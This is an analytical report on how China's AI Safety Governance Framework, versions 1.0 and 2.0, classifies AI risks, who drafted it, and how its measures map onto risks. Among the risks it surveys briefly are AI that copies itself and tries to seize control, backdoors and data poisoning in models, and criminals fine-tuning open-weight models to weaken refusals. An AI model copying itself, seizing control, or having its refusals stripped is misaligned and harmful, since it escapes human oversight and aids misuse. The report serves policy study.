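# How China's AI Safety Governance Framework classifies AI risks: versions 1.0 and 2.0

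## What are the two versions of the framework, and who wrote them?

The AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) is a Chinese guidance document that classifies AI risks and recommends measures against them. TC260, a national standards committee, published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. It has since released version 3.0, on 14 September 2026, which updates the risk classes but keeps the same core logic, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

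The framework lists risks as varied as help with building nuclear weapons, fake news, leaked office secrets, changing attitudes to having children, and an AI that copies itself and tries to take control from humans. A risk's position in that list may reflect how seriously Chinese officials take it, or little more than how a standards committee sorts risks. To tell which, readers need to know something about who made the list and why.

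### The bodies behind it

TC260 is the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of SAC, the Standardization Administration of China, which is in charge of national standards. The committee writes technical standards for cybersecurity and, increasingly, for AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it China's most influential AI standards body. Both are China specialists at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Although the committee's name links it to SAC, they count it among the organisations under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has more power over AI, data and online services than any other Chinese regulator. The CAC guided the work on version 2.0.

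A third body, CNCERT/CC, did most of the organising for version 2.0. It is China's national computer emergency response centre and normally deals with hacking incidents and network failures. The CAC's release notice, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' newsletter post *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, credits the centre with bringing together AI institutions, research institutes and companies, but calls the framework a "technical document" of TC260. According to Geopolitechs, TC260 led the drafting of version 1.0 with input from across China's AI community, and the CAC handled the release.

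Sheehan and Singer note that the acknowledgments of version 2.0 include the best-connected government-adjacent technical organisations, research labs, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Because a regulator, an emergency centre and large developers all contributed, the list of risks probably covers every contributor's concerns, and its order may not reflect any single author's priorities.

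Both versions came out at the CAC's Cybersecurity Week, a public-awareness event held every September. Version 1.0 was released on the first day of the 2024 event, where Gao Lin, who headed the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, counted it among the government's "landmark achievements", according to MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024). Version 2.0 followed at the main forum of the 2025 event.

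### Guidance that can turn into a standard

Neither version is law. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024), a law firm's note to clients, describes version 1.0 as non-binding guidance for developers, service providers and users. The text uses "should" nearly everywhere. For example, developers should test their models regularly, service providers should report security incidents, and "we" should register AI systems above a certain threshold of computing power. The text sets no penalties or deadlines. A company that ignores a recommendation breaks no rule unless a binding law covers the same conduct, as data-protection law often will.

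Guidance of this kind is a regular part of Chinese AI policy. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise concerned with AI safety, describes that policy as layers running from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The CAC has already issued binding rules on generative AI. The newsletter Geopolitechs argues that the CAC has since been in no hurry to add more binding rules and has maintained its influence through TC260 and yearly updates to the framework, which the newsletter likens to a "toolbox".

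Measures in the framework can become binding in roughly three steps. The drafters name a risk and a measure against it in the framework. TC260, the same committee, then writes a technical standard detailed enough for a company to follow or an auditor to check. A regulator can then make the standard binding or build a rule around it. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to move from guidance to binding standards much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 produced a draft plan of the standards required to implement it, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect.

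On 14 September 2024, five days after version 1.0 called for labelling standards, the CAC published draft labelling rules for comment, as Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported at the time. Such rules take longer than five days to draft, so at least some of the framework's recommendations were measures already under way, which the drafters gathered into one place. A recommendation in the framework may lead to a future rule or reflect one that officials are already drafting, and the text alone doesn't show which.

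### One word for safety and security

English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and malfunctions, and "security" for protection against people who mean harm. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全). It is officially translated as "safety" in the framework's title and as part of "cybersecurity" in TC260's name (全国网络安全标准化技术委员会).

Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" each time, and they choose differently. TC260's official English text, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), uses "safety" in its title, "development and security" in one of its opening principles, and "safety and security risks" in a later heading. Mark's law firm calls the document the "AI *Security* Governance Framework". Concordia AI's newsletter uses "safety/security" when paraphrasing the CAC's director on the subject.

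This is why the framework can list hacking and hallucination together. Among the risks that version 1.0 traces to models and algorithms, the entry on hallucination, where a model presents an untruth as fact, comes directly before the entry on adversarial attack, where someone feeds a model doctored inputs to make it fail. Only the second involves an attacker, and in an English-speaking company two different teams might well handle them. Under *anquan*, both are ways in which a system stops being dependable.

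*Anquan* covers much more than computer systems, though. It is also the word in "national security", and version 1.0 uses it for economic security, public health security and "ideological security", which AI-generated content may threaten. Version 1.0 also lists foreign export restrictions on chips as a danger to the *anquan* of the supply chain. TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies, published a week after version 2.0, are similarly broad. They sort incidents into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and a model that gives out hacking techniques falls under harmful content, according to AI Safety in China.

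The title will mislead readers who know "AI safety" from English-language research, where it often means keeping powerful models from doing catastrophic harm. A Chinese document about AI *anquan* would look incomplete to its first readers if it left out data leaks and illegal content, so the breadth of the list is unsurprising and is not good evidence that someone tried to bury catastrophic risks among lesser ones.

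### The parts of the document

Version 1.0 is 27 pages long in English. It opens with four principles: be inclusive towards innovation while ensuring safety, track risks and adjust quickly, combine technical with managerial controls, and cooperate internationally. After a short outline, it divides risks into two main classes: inherent risks, which the drafters trace to the technology itself, and application risks, which they trace to its use or abuse.

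The next chapter lists 21 technical measures in the same order as the risks. They range from broad goals, such as making models easier to explain, to specific steps, such as having developers keep sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training data. The framework then lists ten "comprehensive governance measures", mostly for government and industry as a whole. These include sorting AI systems into tiers, labelling AI output, funding research on explainability, training specialists and sharing information about incidents.

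The last chapter gives 35 safety guidelines for four groups: model developers, service providers, users in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure, and the general public. The guidelines vary widely in importance, from finding reliable ways to align models with human values (for developers) to picking strong passwords (for users in key sectors).

A table at the end pairs each risk with technical and governance measures. For example, the drafters classify hallucination as "unreliable output". The table lists two technical measures for it, better explainability and secure development standards, along with governance measures that include research on explainability and a system for responsible research and development. The governance measures are less specific than the technical ones because they apply to whole groups of risks. All the application risks, from office staff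 pasting secrets into a chatbot to the design of biological weapons, share the same five governance measures.

Version 2.0 keeps this structure and adds detail, as explained in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that posts a standards expert to China. The drafters added a third class of risks for the wider social and environmental effects of AI, and a method for grading how serious a risk is. They also reorganized the guidelines by the life cycle of an AI system instead of by the four groups of people. Jiang's China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025) also mentions a new governance principle about trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI.

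Version 2.0 is better organised and more detailed than version 1.0, but both give practical instructions. Geopolitechs therefore seems to exaggerate the difference when it calls version 1.0 a "declaration" and version 2.0 an "instruction manual". As evidence, the newsletter cites version 2.0's more than 30 life-cycle guidelines, including a mechanism for rolling a model back to an earlier version, and its call for rule-making through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS, which it treats as new. Version 1.0 already had 35 guidelines, including one that commercial models should be able to revert to previous versions, and it named all four forums.

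### Whom the drafters wrote it for

The drafters write in the first paragraph of version 1.0 that the framework's purpose is to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals President Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023, and to build consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. In the last of the version's ten governance measures, they call for an international AI institution within the UN and a greater voice for developing countries. TC260 issued an official English text of both versions. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state media outlet Science and Technology Daily, presents version 2.0 as a sign of China's commitment to multilateral cooperation.

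Sheehan and Singer nevertheless judge the framework's audience to be primarily domestic. This matters, they explain, because a document written mainly for foreign governments would be mainly diplomacy, while one written for Chinese regulators and developers is much more likely to reflect what Chinese experts really think about AI risk and to foreshadow the rules they will write.

Their best argument is that version 1.0 led to work on Chinese standards within months, and that version 2.0 asks the regulators of individual sectors to adapt its grading system to their own fields. They also point out that TC260 launched version 2.0 at the CAC's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the UN General Assembly met the following week. At the Assembly, China instead presented an initiative on international cooperation in applying AI.

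The choice of venue is weaker evidence of the framework's intended audience than it seems, because a standards committee would hardly launch its papers at the UN General Assembly whomever it hoped to reach. It is more telling that Chinese diplomats have brought other documents when they wanted to present one on AI to other governments. Two weeks after version 1.0 came out, for example, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced a separate plan at the UN to help developing countries build AI capacity, as AI Safety in China reported.

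Some evidence counts against Sheehan and Singer's view. TC260 twice produced an official translation, and a few entries read more like diplomacy than engineering. The entry on supply chains, for example, includes a complaint about "certain countries" that use "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase surely aimed at Washington. Both sides cite Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology. In Jiang's article, Hong stresses how closely version 2.0 matches American and European practice on labelling AI content and calls it a Chinese solution for global governance. Sheehan and Singer cite Hong for the view that version 2.0 brings existential risks into Chinese policymaking.

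On balance, the standards are stronger evidence than the translation. They take committees months of work, and they bind, or at least steer, Chinese companies. An English translation takes little effort and shows only that the drafters wanted foreigners to be able to read the document. Sheehan and Singer accept this, and they think China also means to lead by example.

It is less certain that the framework reflects real Chinese thinking just because it is written for a domestic audience, since domestic guidance can contain entries that nobody plans to act on soon. TC260's emergency guidelines, published a week after version 2.0 and plainly meant for Chinese companies, cover content, data and cyberattacks in detail but omit loss of control.

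## How does version 1.0 sort AI risks?

Version 1.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) sorts risks by whether they come from "the technology itself" or "its application". According to its chapter on risks, they can arise at any stage, from design through training to maintenance. Inherent risks stem from technical flaws, and application risks stem from "misuse, abuse, and malicious use of AI".

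These two wordings of the rule don't quite match, because "application" covers every use of AI, while "misuse, abuse, and malicious use" covers only bad use. In practice, the framework follows the broader wording. It counts the danger to patients from a hospital's diagnostic system as an application risk, even when the hospital runs the system exactly as the maker intended.

Version 1.0 divides its two classes of risk into seven groups. It names the three inherent groups after parts of the technology: models and algorithms, data, and AI systems. It names the four application groups mostly after what AI can harm: cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking ("cognitive risks"), and values and the social order ("ethical risks"). Some dangers appear in both classes because a single accident often involves both a fault inside the AI and the damage it does.

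Version 1.0 lists areas where AI could cause harm, but it does not rank them or state how severe the harm would be. The law firm DLA Piper, in *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which places AI systems on four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and sets rules for each.

### Two classes, not three

The newsletter Geopolitechs wrongly says that version 1.0 already had a third type of risk, "derivative risks", for indirect social and environmental effects. Its examples are lost jobs, the electricity that data centres use, students who lose their creativity by relying on AI, and AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control.

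Version 1.0 sorts AI risks into only two classes, inherent risks and risks in applications. The same two appear in its contents page, its chapter on risks and the table at the end. Descriptions written before version 2.0 also give two classes. DLA Piper wrote of "two overarching categories" three days after the release, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), from a project that collects published lists of AI risks, describes the same division.

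Version 1.0 does mention two of the newsletter's examples, self-aware AI and, vaguely, changing views on employment, but it lists both as application risks. It doesn't mention the electricity use of data centres or the creativity of students. Sheehan and Singer quote a warning about "independent learning, research, and creative capacity" from version 2.0, so Geopolitechs probably made the mistake by reading the newer version's classes back into the older one. Anyone who relies on its account will think that version 2.0 only filled in a class that already existed.

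### The full list

The drafters name 26 risks, 13 in each class. The table below gives them in the original order, with some names slightly shortened.

| Class and group | Risk | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent: models and algorithms | Explainability | Nobody can trace how a model reached its output |
| | Bias and discrimination | Prejudice enters through the design or poor data |
| | Robustness | The system fails in changing or hostile conditions |
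| | Stealing and tampering | Outsiders copy or alter the model |
| | Unreliable output | The model presents untruths as fact |
| | Adversarial attack | Doctored inputs cause wrong outputs |
| Inherent: data | Illegal collection and use of data | Someone gathers data without consent or uses it improperly |
| | Improper content and poisoning in training data | Harmful or sabotaged examples shape the model |
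| | Unregulated training data annotation | Careless labelling teaches the model errors |
| | Data leakage | Personal or other data gets out |
| Inherent: AI systems | Exploitation through defects and backdoors | Attackers use weaknesses in the software tools |
| | Computing infrastructure security | Attackers drain computing power, or threats spread between machines |
| | Supply chain security | Foreign restrictions cut off chips, software and tools |
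| Application: cyberspace | Information and content safety | AI spreads false, illegal or harmful content |
| | Confusing facts, misleading users, and bypassing authentication | Unlabelled or realistic AI output fools people and identity checks |
| | Information leakage due to improper usage | Staff type secrets into an AI service |
| | Abuse for cyberattacks | Attackers use AI to work faster or with less skill |
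| | Security flaw transmission caused by model reuse | Flaws in one model pass to others built on it |
| Application: real world | Traditional economic and social security risks | AI errors or failures harm people, property or the economy |
| | Illegal and criminal activities | AI helps with terrorism, violence, gambling or drug crime |
| | Misuse of dual-use items and technologies | AI makes weapons easier to design or obtain |
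| Application: cognitive | "Information cocoons" | Personalised services narrow what people see |
| | Cognitive warfare | Fake content and bots sway opinion and interfere in other countries |
| Application: ethical | Social discrimination, prejudice and the intelligence divide | Profiling leads to unequal treatment, and gaps between regions grow |
| | Challenging traditional social order | AI changes industry and attitudes to work, fertility and education |
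| | AI becoming uncontrollable in the future | AI copies itself and tries to seize control |

The even split of 13 and 13 is weak evidence of the drafters' priorities, because the entries differ so much in scope. Mislabelled training data has its own entry, while nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles and cyber weapons share one.

### What can go wrong inside the technology

The risks from models and algorithms begin with how deep learning works. During training, a computer adjusts a deep-learning model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit the training examples, so no programmer writes the rules the model follows. There may be billions of parameters, and nobody can find the reason for an output by just reading them. Version 1.0 describes this as a "black-box or grey-box" process and attributes the explainability risk to it. When an output is wrong, engineers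 struggle to correct it quickly or to establish who is accountable.

Version 1.0 traces the robustness risk to the size and non-linearity of neural networks. In a non-linear system, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, so a model may make poor decisions when its surroundings change or when someone deliberately interferes with it.

Version 1.0 gives two causes of bias. People may bring their own prejudices into the design, deliberately or by accident, and poor-quality data may introduce unintended prejudices into the model. The framework mentions discrimination by ethnicity, religion, nationality and region.

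Stealing and tampering target a model's parameters, structure and functions. Attackers may steal information with an inversion attack, which uses a model's responses to infer information inside it. They may also change the model or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. The framework lists stolen trade secrets, wrong decisions and breakdowns as risks. Adversarial attacks mislead a model with specially crafted inputs, without changing the model itself.

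Unreliable output is the one entry in this group without a technical cause. The drafters don't explain why generative models hallucinate.

Data risks can arise at any stage from collection to use. Developers may collect training data without consent, and service providers may mishandle what users type in. The training data may contain false, biased or pirated material, or come from too narrow a range of sources, which may lead the model to produce harmful content. An attacker can also "poison" the data by inserting errors. According to the framework, poisoning disturbs the model's "probability distribution". A language model, for instance, chooses each word based on how likely it is to come next, and poisoned data changes those likelihoods.

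Annotation means labelling data so that a model can learn from it, for instance by marking which pictures contain a pedestrian. Version 1.0 lists incomplete guidelines, unqualified annotators and labelling mistakes as sources of risk. Bad labels can make a model less accurate, amplify discrimination and weaken its ability to generalise to cases that weren't in the training data. Data can also leak at any stage, through sloppy processing, unauthorised access, an attack, or a conversation in which someone tricks the system into revealing it.

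The last group of risks concerns the software and hardware around the model. Developers build AI with shared toolkits, code libraries and standard interfaces, and attackers can exploit a flaw in any of these. Some also contain deliberately planted backdoors. The computing infrastructure links many different machines, so an attacker can waste its capacity, and a threat in one part can spread to another. Finally, the industry depends on a global supply chain for its chips, software and tools, and the framework warns that other countries could disrupt it.

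### How the drafters match risks with measures

Version 1.0 ends with a table that already pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures, a pairing Sheehan and Singer see as the core of version 2.0. Each row lists a risk and its group, then the technical countermeasures, given only as codes such as "4.1.2 (e)", and then the governance measures.

The codes refer to the chapter on technical measures. In "4.1.2 (e)", the 4 is the chapter, the 1 is the inherent class, the 2 is the data group, and the (e) is the measure, which is to use truthful and diverse training data from legitimate sources and filter out wrong or biased data.

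The row on improper content and poisoning in training data is the longest, with five technical measures:

- protect intellectual property when selecting training data and producing outputs;
- keep sensitive data about weapons of mass destruction and missiles out of the training data;
- follow the data protection rules where the training data contains sensitive personal information or "important data", a Chinese legal category for data that may affect national security or the public interest;
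- use truthful, diverse data and filter out errors;
- obey the rules on moving data across borders and on exporting models.

The governance column also adds better regulation of data security and personal information. Most of these measures address the "improper content" half of the risk, but the export rules hardly relate to the risk. Only filtering out errors would do much against someone who deliberately plants bad examples, and it would catch only those that look wrong.

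Every row in the table takes its technical measures from its own group. Each of the ten governance measures also appears in only one place, with two beside the model risks, one beside the data risks, two beside the system risks, and five beside the application risks as a group. A risk's place in the list therefore determines which measures the drafters match with it, and this produces some odd gaps. The measure on sharing information and responding to emergencies covers all AI incidents but appears only beside the system risks. Similarly, the row on weapons misuse lacks the rule about keeping weapons data out of training, because that rule belongs to the data group.

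A measure may be relevant to a risk even if the table doesn't connect them. The drafters ask developers, providers and users to apply the technical measures generally, and the table works better as an index than as a complete plan for dealing with each risk.

### One wrong dose, two entries

If an AI system that advises a hospital on treatment invents a dosage ten times too high, the error counts as "unreliable output" within the inherent class. The measures the table lists for hallucination, such as better explainability, are tasks for model developers.

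The same event also belongs to the application class. The entry on traditional economic and social security risks mentions "smart diagnosis and treatment" and warns that hallucinations and wrong decisions can threaten users' personal safety. Unlike the entry on unreliable output, which is about the model, this one is about the patient.

The table is little help here. The only technical measure in that row is to trace the end use of AI systems to prevent people from using them to make weapons of mass destruction, which would not help the patient. The other measure in the same group restricts an AI system to a preset range of services. It would suit a hospital better, so the drafters may have entered the wrong letter. Emergency controls for AI systems that affect people's health and safety would also suit a hospital, but the drafters put them in the ethical group.

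The safety guidelines, which the table leaves out, contain the most useful advice for the hospital. They advise service providers to make sure that users understand how accurate a product is. They also advise users in key sectors, including those that affect people's health, to avoid relying completely on AI for decisions and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

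*Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that found this kind of error. Researchers asked a chatbot built into a search engine ten questions about each of 50 commonly prescribed drugs. Only 54% of the answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22% could lead to severe harm or death. Patients could be harmed this way just by asking an ordinary question, without any misuse or malice, which is another reason to read the application class as covering every kind of use.

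### Where the rule strains

Nine of the 13 inherent risks involve deliberate wrongdoing, such as stealing a model, poisoning its data or collecting data illegally, so the two classes don't simply separate technical flaws from people's conduct. Version 1.0 evidently sorts wrongdoing by which part of the technology it targets. An attack on a model is an inherent risk, while an attack that uses a model is an application risk.

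Jia and colleagues, most of whom work at Guangzhou University, also divide risks into inherent and application risks, but they do so by whether an outsider caused the harm on purpose. Of 523 cases from research papers and incident reports, they attributed 255 to the model's own workings and 268 to somebody's deliberate action. Adversarial attacks, data poisoning and model theft are application risks under their test but inherent risks in version 1.0. Hallucination is an inherent risk under both.

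Their test gives clearer answers, and it separates accidents from attacks, which often need different defences. It is less suited to harm from ordinary use, such as a change in how people work. The drafters' approach suits a developer who wants to check one component at a time, because it groups sabotaged data with badly labelled data, and cleaning the data helps against both. But Chinese experts don't all mean the same thing by "inherent" and "application", so a risk's class in version 1.0 is weak evidence of how they think the danger arises.

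Bias is harder to place because it is in the names of two risks, an inherent one and an ethical one ("discrimination and prejudice"). It also comes up in the descriptions of hallucination, improper training data, annotation and content safety. Naming it in both classes makes sense in principle. A recruiter's model may mark down women because of its training data, although the recruiter never intended it. A lender may use an accurate model to sort people by social status and turn some of them away. Version 1.0 puts the recruiter's problem in the inherent class and the lender's in the application class. However, the technical measure it matches with the lender's conduct is filtering training data and checking outputs, which would do little to stop someone who wants to discriminate.

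Foreign export restrictions fit neither half of the rule, because a government that blocks chip sales hasn't misused AI and its decision isn't a flaw in the technology. The best argument for calling this risk inherent is that the drafters present reliance on a global supply chain as a basic feature of the AI industry, so the weakness is built in even if the threat is external. They also place risks by the component affected, and chips are part of an AI system. But the technical measure in this row is mostly about tracking and repairing weaknesses in hardware and software, which won't replace a chip that a company can't buy. The governance measure responds more directly by calling for open-source technology and joint development of chips.

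Uncontrollable AI is the opposite case. The drafters attribute it to the fast development of the technology and don't mention users, so judged by its source it should be an inherent risk. They instead listed it last among the ethical risks in the application class, probably because that group collects harms to society as a whole. As a result, research on explainability, which the drafters hope will prevent harm from "unintended decisions made by AI systems", appears in the table only beside the risks from models and algorithms, not beside uncontrollable AI.

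## What did version 2.0 change in the sorting?

Version 2.0 kept the two classes of version 1.0, inherent and application risks, and added a third. SESEC gives its name as "derivative risks from AI applications" and says it covers the effects of large-scale AI adoption on society and the environment. Its examples are lost jobs, pressure on energy and other resources, amplified bias, and threats to education and innovation. Version 1.0 covered only some of these, mostly in the ethical group at the end of the application class.

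### Harm from one use and the effects of many

A fraudster who clones a woman's voice to trick her father into sending money creates an application risk, because someone used AI to cause the loss and the police can look for the culprit. The risk is derivative when thousands of companies replace their call-centre staff with chatbots and the occupation shrinks. Each chatbot may answer politely and correctly, and no company has misused anything. The harm comes from the number of companies that made the same choice.

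Version 1.0 had no natural place for harm that comes from neither a flaw nor misuse, such as unemployment. This kind of harm needs different remedies. A developer can test a model for hallucinations before releasing it, and a service provider can close a fraudster's account. But a developer can't test a model for unemployment, which depends on how many firms buy the product and what other work their staff can find. Closing accounts wouldn't help either, since no customer has done anything wrong.

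The Chinese word for the third class is 衍生, which describes something that grows out of something else. English translations of it vary. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps all three classes, but its English contents page has "secondary safety risks" in the chapter on risks and "derivative safety risks" in the chapter on countermeasures. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses "endogenous" where TC260 uses "inherent". Readers who compare English sources may therefore count five classes instead of three.

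The third class is also less tidy than SESEC's description suggests. Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters included emotional dependence on AI among the wider risks to society, though one person can develop it with one chatbot. Geopolitechs gives AI that escapes human control as an example of a derivative risk, which would take only one system. Wen Yuheng, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law's AI law institute, probably comes closer in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), describing the addition as derivative risks to employment and in ethics. In other words, the drafters combined the effects of mass adoption with most of what they had called ethical risks a year earlier.

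Version 2.0 weakens a common description of the framework. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for people who audit AI systems, contrasts TC260's approach with others because it sorts risks by source rather than by area of harm. That was roughly true of the two classes in version 1.0, though not of the application groups. But employment and the environment are areas of harm. Someone could lose a job because a faulty product bankrupted the employer or because an excellent one replaced the staff.

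### The new list beside the old one

Sheehan and Singer count "nearly thirty" risks in version 2.0, against 26 in version 1.0. If they counted by the drafters' headings, the list grew by about three. But they and SESEC together describe more new topics than that, including criminals who train their own models, energy use, scientific ethics, emotional dependence, and harm to people's ability to learn.

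The drafters either put several of these topics in one entry or merged some old entries to make room. Version 1.0 had obvious candidates for merging, such as its neighbouring entries on false content and on content that confuses people. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters dropped any risk outright.

The table below compares the main entries of version 1.0 with their successors in version 2.0. It describes version 2.0 using Geopolitechs' examples of the three classes, although the newsletter gave them for version 1.0. Lin's summary of version 2.0 in Science and Technology Daily does not use the official class names.

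| Entry in version 1.0, with its class | Place in version 2.0 | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability (inherent) | Inherent | Stayed | Geopolitechs |
| Bias, robustness and adversarial attack (inherent) | Technical issues | Stayed | Lin |
| Data poisoning and data leakage (inherent) | Data risks | Stayed | Lin |
| Defects and backdoors in the tools around a model (inherent) | Application | Probably moved | Geopolitechs, Lin |
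| Fake content that misleads people (application) | Application | Stayed | Geopolitechs |
| Flaws passed on when developers reuse a model (application) | Now covers open-source models by name | Widened | Sheehan and Singer |
| Economic and social security, including infrastructure failures (application) | Application | Stayed | Geopolitechs |
| Weapons and other dual-use items (application) | Application, with more on weapons knowledge | Stayed and grew | Geopolitechs, Sheehan and Singer |
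| Discrimination and prejudice (application, ethical group) | Derivative, as amplified bias | Moved | SESEC |
| Challenges to the social order (application, ethical group) | Derivative, with jobs as a topic of their own | Moved and split | SESEC, Sheehan and Singer |
| Uncontrollable AI (application, ethical group) | Derivative | Moved | Geopolitechs |
| No entry | Criminals who train "malicious models" | New | Sheehan and Singer |
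| No entry | Derivative: energy and resources | New | SESEC |
| No entry | Derivative: education and innovation | New, apart from a passing mention of views on education | SESEC |
| No entry | Scientific ethics in fields such as biology and genetics | New | Sheehan and Singer |
| No entry | Emotional dependence on AI | New | Sheehan and Singer |

Most of the movement is at the end of the old list. The ethical group had three entries in version 1.0, and all three have successors in version 2.0's derivative class. The new class therefore keeps the old group's odd mixture of unfair lending, changing attitudes to fertility and AI that seizes power, and adds energy use and schooling. The new heading fits its contents better, because an unfair society or a shrinking labour market is easier to describe as a by-product of AI than as a kind of "misuse".

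Version 2.0 also seems to have moved flaws in the software tools and computing infrastructure around a model from inherent risks to application risks. Geopolitechs counts "flaws in chips or software" as an application risk, and Lin lists "vulnerabilities" under application security. Both are loose summaries, so the evidence is thin, but they agree. The move would make sense, because a bug in a code library is an ordinary software problem that would exist without AI. The inherent class would then cover the model and its data, which are what people usually mean by the technology "itself".

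### Why the drafters revised the list after a year

Jiang reports that the drafters explained in the preface that they revised the framework because breakthroughs in reasoning models and lightweight open-source models had exceeded expectations. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, which made the best systems better at mathematics, programming and planning. Lightweight models are small enough to run on modest hardware, and open-source models are free for anyone to download, so many more people could use capable systems.

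Geopolitechs's own account of the year adds AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and progress on brain-computer interfaces. Agents became a much bigger concern later, and TC260 gave them a separate appendix only in version 3.0.

These reasons explain only some of the changes. Open-source models led directly to the new material about them, and more capable systems are a good reason to write more about weapons and loss of control. But neither reason accounts for the third class of risk, because offices were already replacing staff with software and data centres were already using a great deal of electricity when version 1.0 came out.

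Government policy is a likelier explanation. Sheehan and Singer note that version 2.0 appeared as the Communist Party was promoting its AI+ Plan, which aims to spread AI through the economy, society and government. They think the framework reflects some of the party's fears, including the effects of AI on work and education. Officials promoting AI in every industry have an obvious reason to consider the effects of widespread use. This link is inferred from timing, but it fits a class that SESEC defines by "large-scale AI adoption".

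Foreign work on AI safety may also have influenced the change. Hong Yanqing, the Beijing Institute of Technology professor, told China Daily that countries and international organisations were producing AI safety rules in quick succession and that version 2.0 brought China's framework further into line with international norms. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international panel of experts, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, and the last of these resembles version 2.0's third class, derivative risks. The resemblance is only partial, because TC260 still keeps attacks on models among the inherent risks, next to malfunctions. It also doesn't prove that TC260 borrowed the class, since anyone who starts with faults and misuse will soon notice harms that are neither.

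### Flaws that spread from open-source models

Sheehan and Singer count the new material on open-source models among the three main substantive changes in version 2.0, along with the material on social effects and on catastrophic risks. They attribute the open-source material to how quickly Chinese developers have been releasing such models. In this debate, "open-source" usually means that a developer has published a model's weights (its trained parameters), so that others can run the model on their own computers and alter it.

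The first danger is that a model's flaws can spread to other models built from it. Most companies don't train a large model from scratch. They take an existing one, called a base or foundation model, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples, such as a bank's past conversations with customers. Fine-tuning usually changes the parameters only slightly, so the new model keeps most of what the base model learned, including its faults. If an attacker finds a phrasing that makes the base model ignore its safety rules, the same phrasing may also work on the bank's chatbot, a hospital's assistant and any other model built from it.

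According to Sheehan and Singer, the drafters are concerned that such defects will grow as well as spread. Companies may build new models on top of models that others have already fine-tuned, and the people running the final product may not know which models it was built on. Flaws are also harder to fix once a company has published a model's weights, because it can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. A company that offers its model only as an online service can fix a flaw on its own servers for every customer at once.

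TC260 already had an entry in version 1.0 on security flaws that pass from one model to others through reuse, and these flaws spread the same way whether or not the base model is open. Sheehan and Singer are therefore a little too generous on this first danger when they call version 2.0 the first authoritative discussion of risks from models with open weights. Version 2.0 adds the explicit link to open-source models, which are the hardest to recall when they have a flaw.

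The second danger is newer. The drafters, as quoted by Sheehan and Singer, warn that open models will help criminals train "malicious models" of their own. Open weights spare criminals the great deal of computing power, data and skill needed to train a capable model from scratch. They can fine-tune an existing model on fraudulent emails or malicious code, which can also weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Smaller models cost less to fine-tune. Criminals can then run the model on a private machine, where no service provider will notice suspicious requests or close the account. Much of the guidance in version 1.0 is advice to service providers, which doesn't help when there is no provider.

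### The single countermeasure

The drafters' one technical countermeasure to these risks is to strengthen "assessment of security flaws propagation from foundation models and open-source models". Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying because it only calls for better assessment.

Their complaint looks right, and the measure has other problems they don't discuss. Assessment might find the phrasing that gets past a base model's safety rules, but the measure, as they quote it, doesn't make anyone responsible for fixing the flaw or warning the companies that have built on the model. It also doesn't address the second danger at all. Criminals want a base model that works well, and a thorough search for defects would, if anything, give them a better one.

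Even as a way of finding flaws, the measure depends on a system for assessing AI safety that China doesn't yet have in full. Version 2.0 elsewhere recommends "establishing an AI safety assessment system". Sheehan and Singer note that the science of measuring AI safety is immature everywhere, and that China's evaluation of frontier risks lags behind that of the United States.

The drafters have some defence. Sheehan and Singer are judging the technical countermeasures, but Geopolitechs also lists "open-source and supply chain security" among version 2.0's governance measures. The framework's deployment guidelines include checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities, and a careful company could extend those checks to the models it downloads. The surest way to prevent criminals from retraining a model is to keep its weights private, but the Chinese government has generally supported open-source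 models. A committee whose acknowledgments include Alibaba, one of the largest publishers of such models, was unlikely to recommend withholding weights. This may be why Sheehan and Singer still consider it significant that version 2.0 even acknowledges that criminals could misuse open models.

### Risks that could sit in either class

The line between application and derivative risks is clear for the voice-cloning fraudster and the call centres, but much less clear for discrimination. Version 1.0 classed a lender's use of AI to turn away poor applicants as an application risk. If every lender buys a similar model, the same people may be refused everywhere, entrenching existing inequality, which is a derivative risk. SESEC places "bias amplification" in the new derivative class, which suits the second case. But discrimination by a single lender is still a risk, and it harms applicants whether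 or not other lenders do the same.

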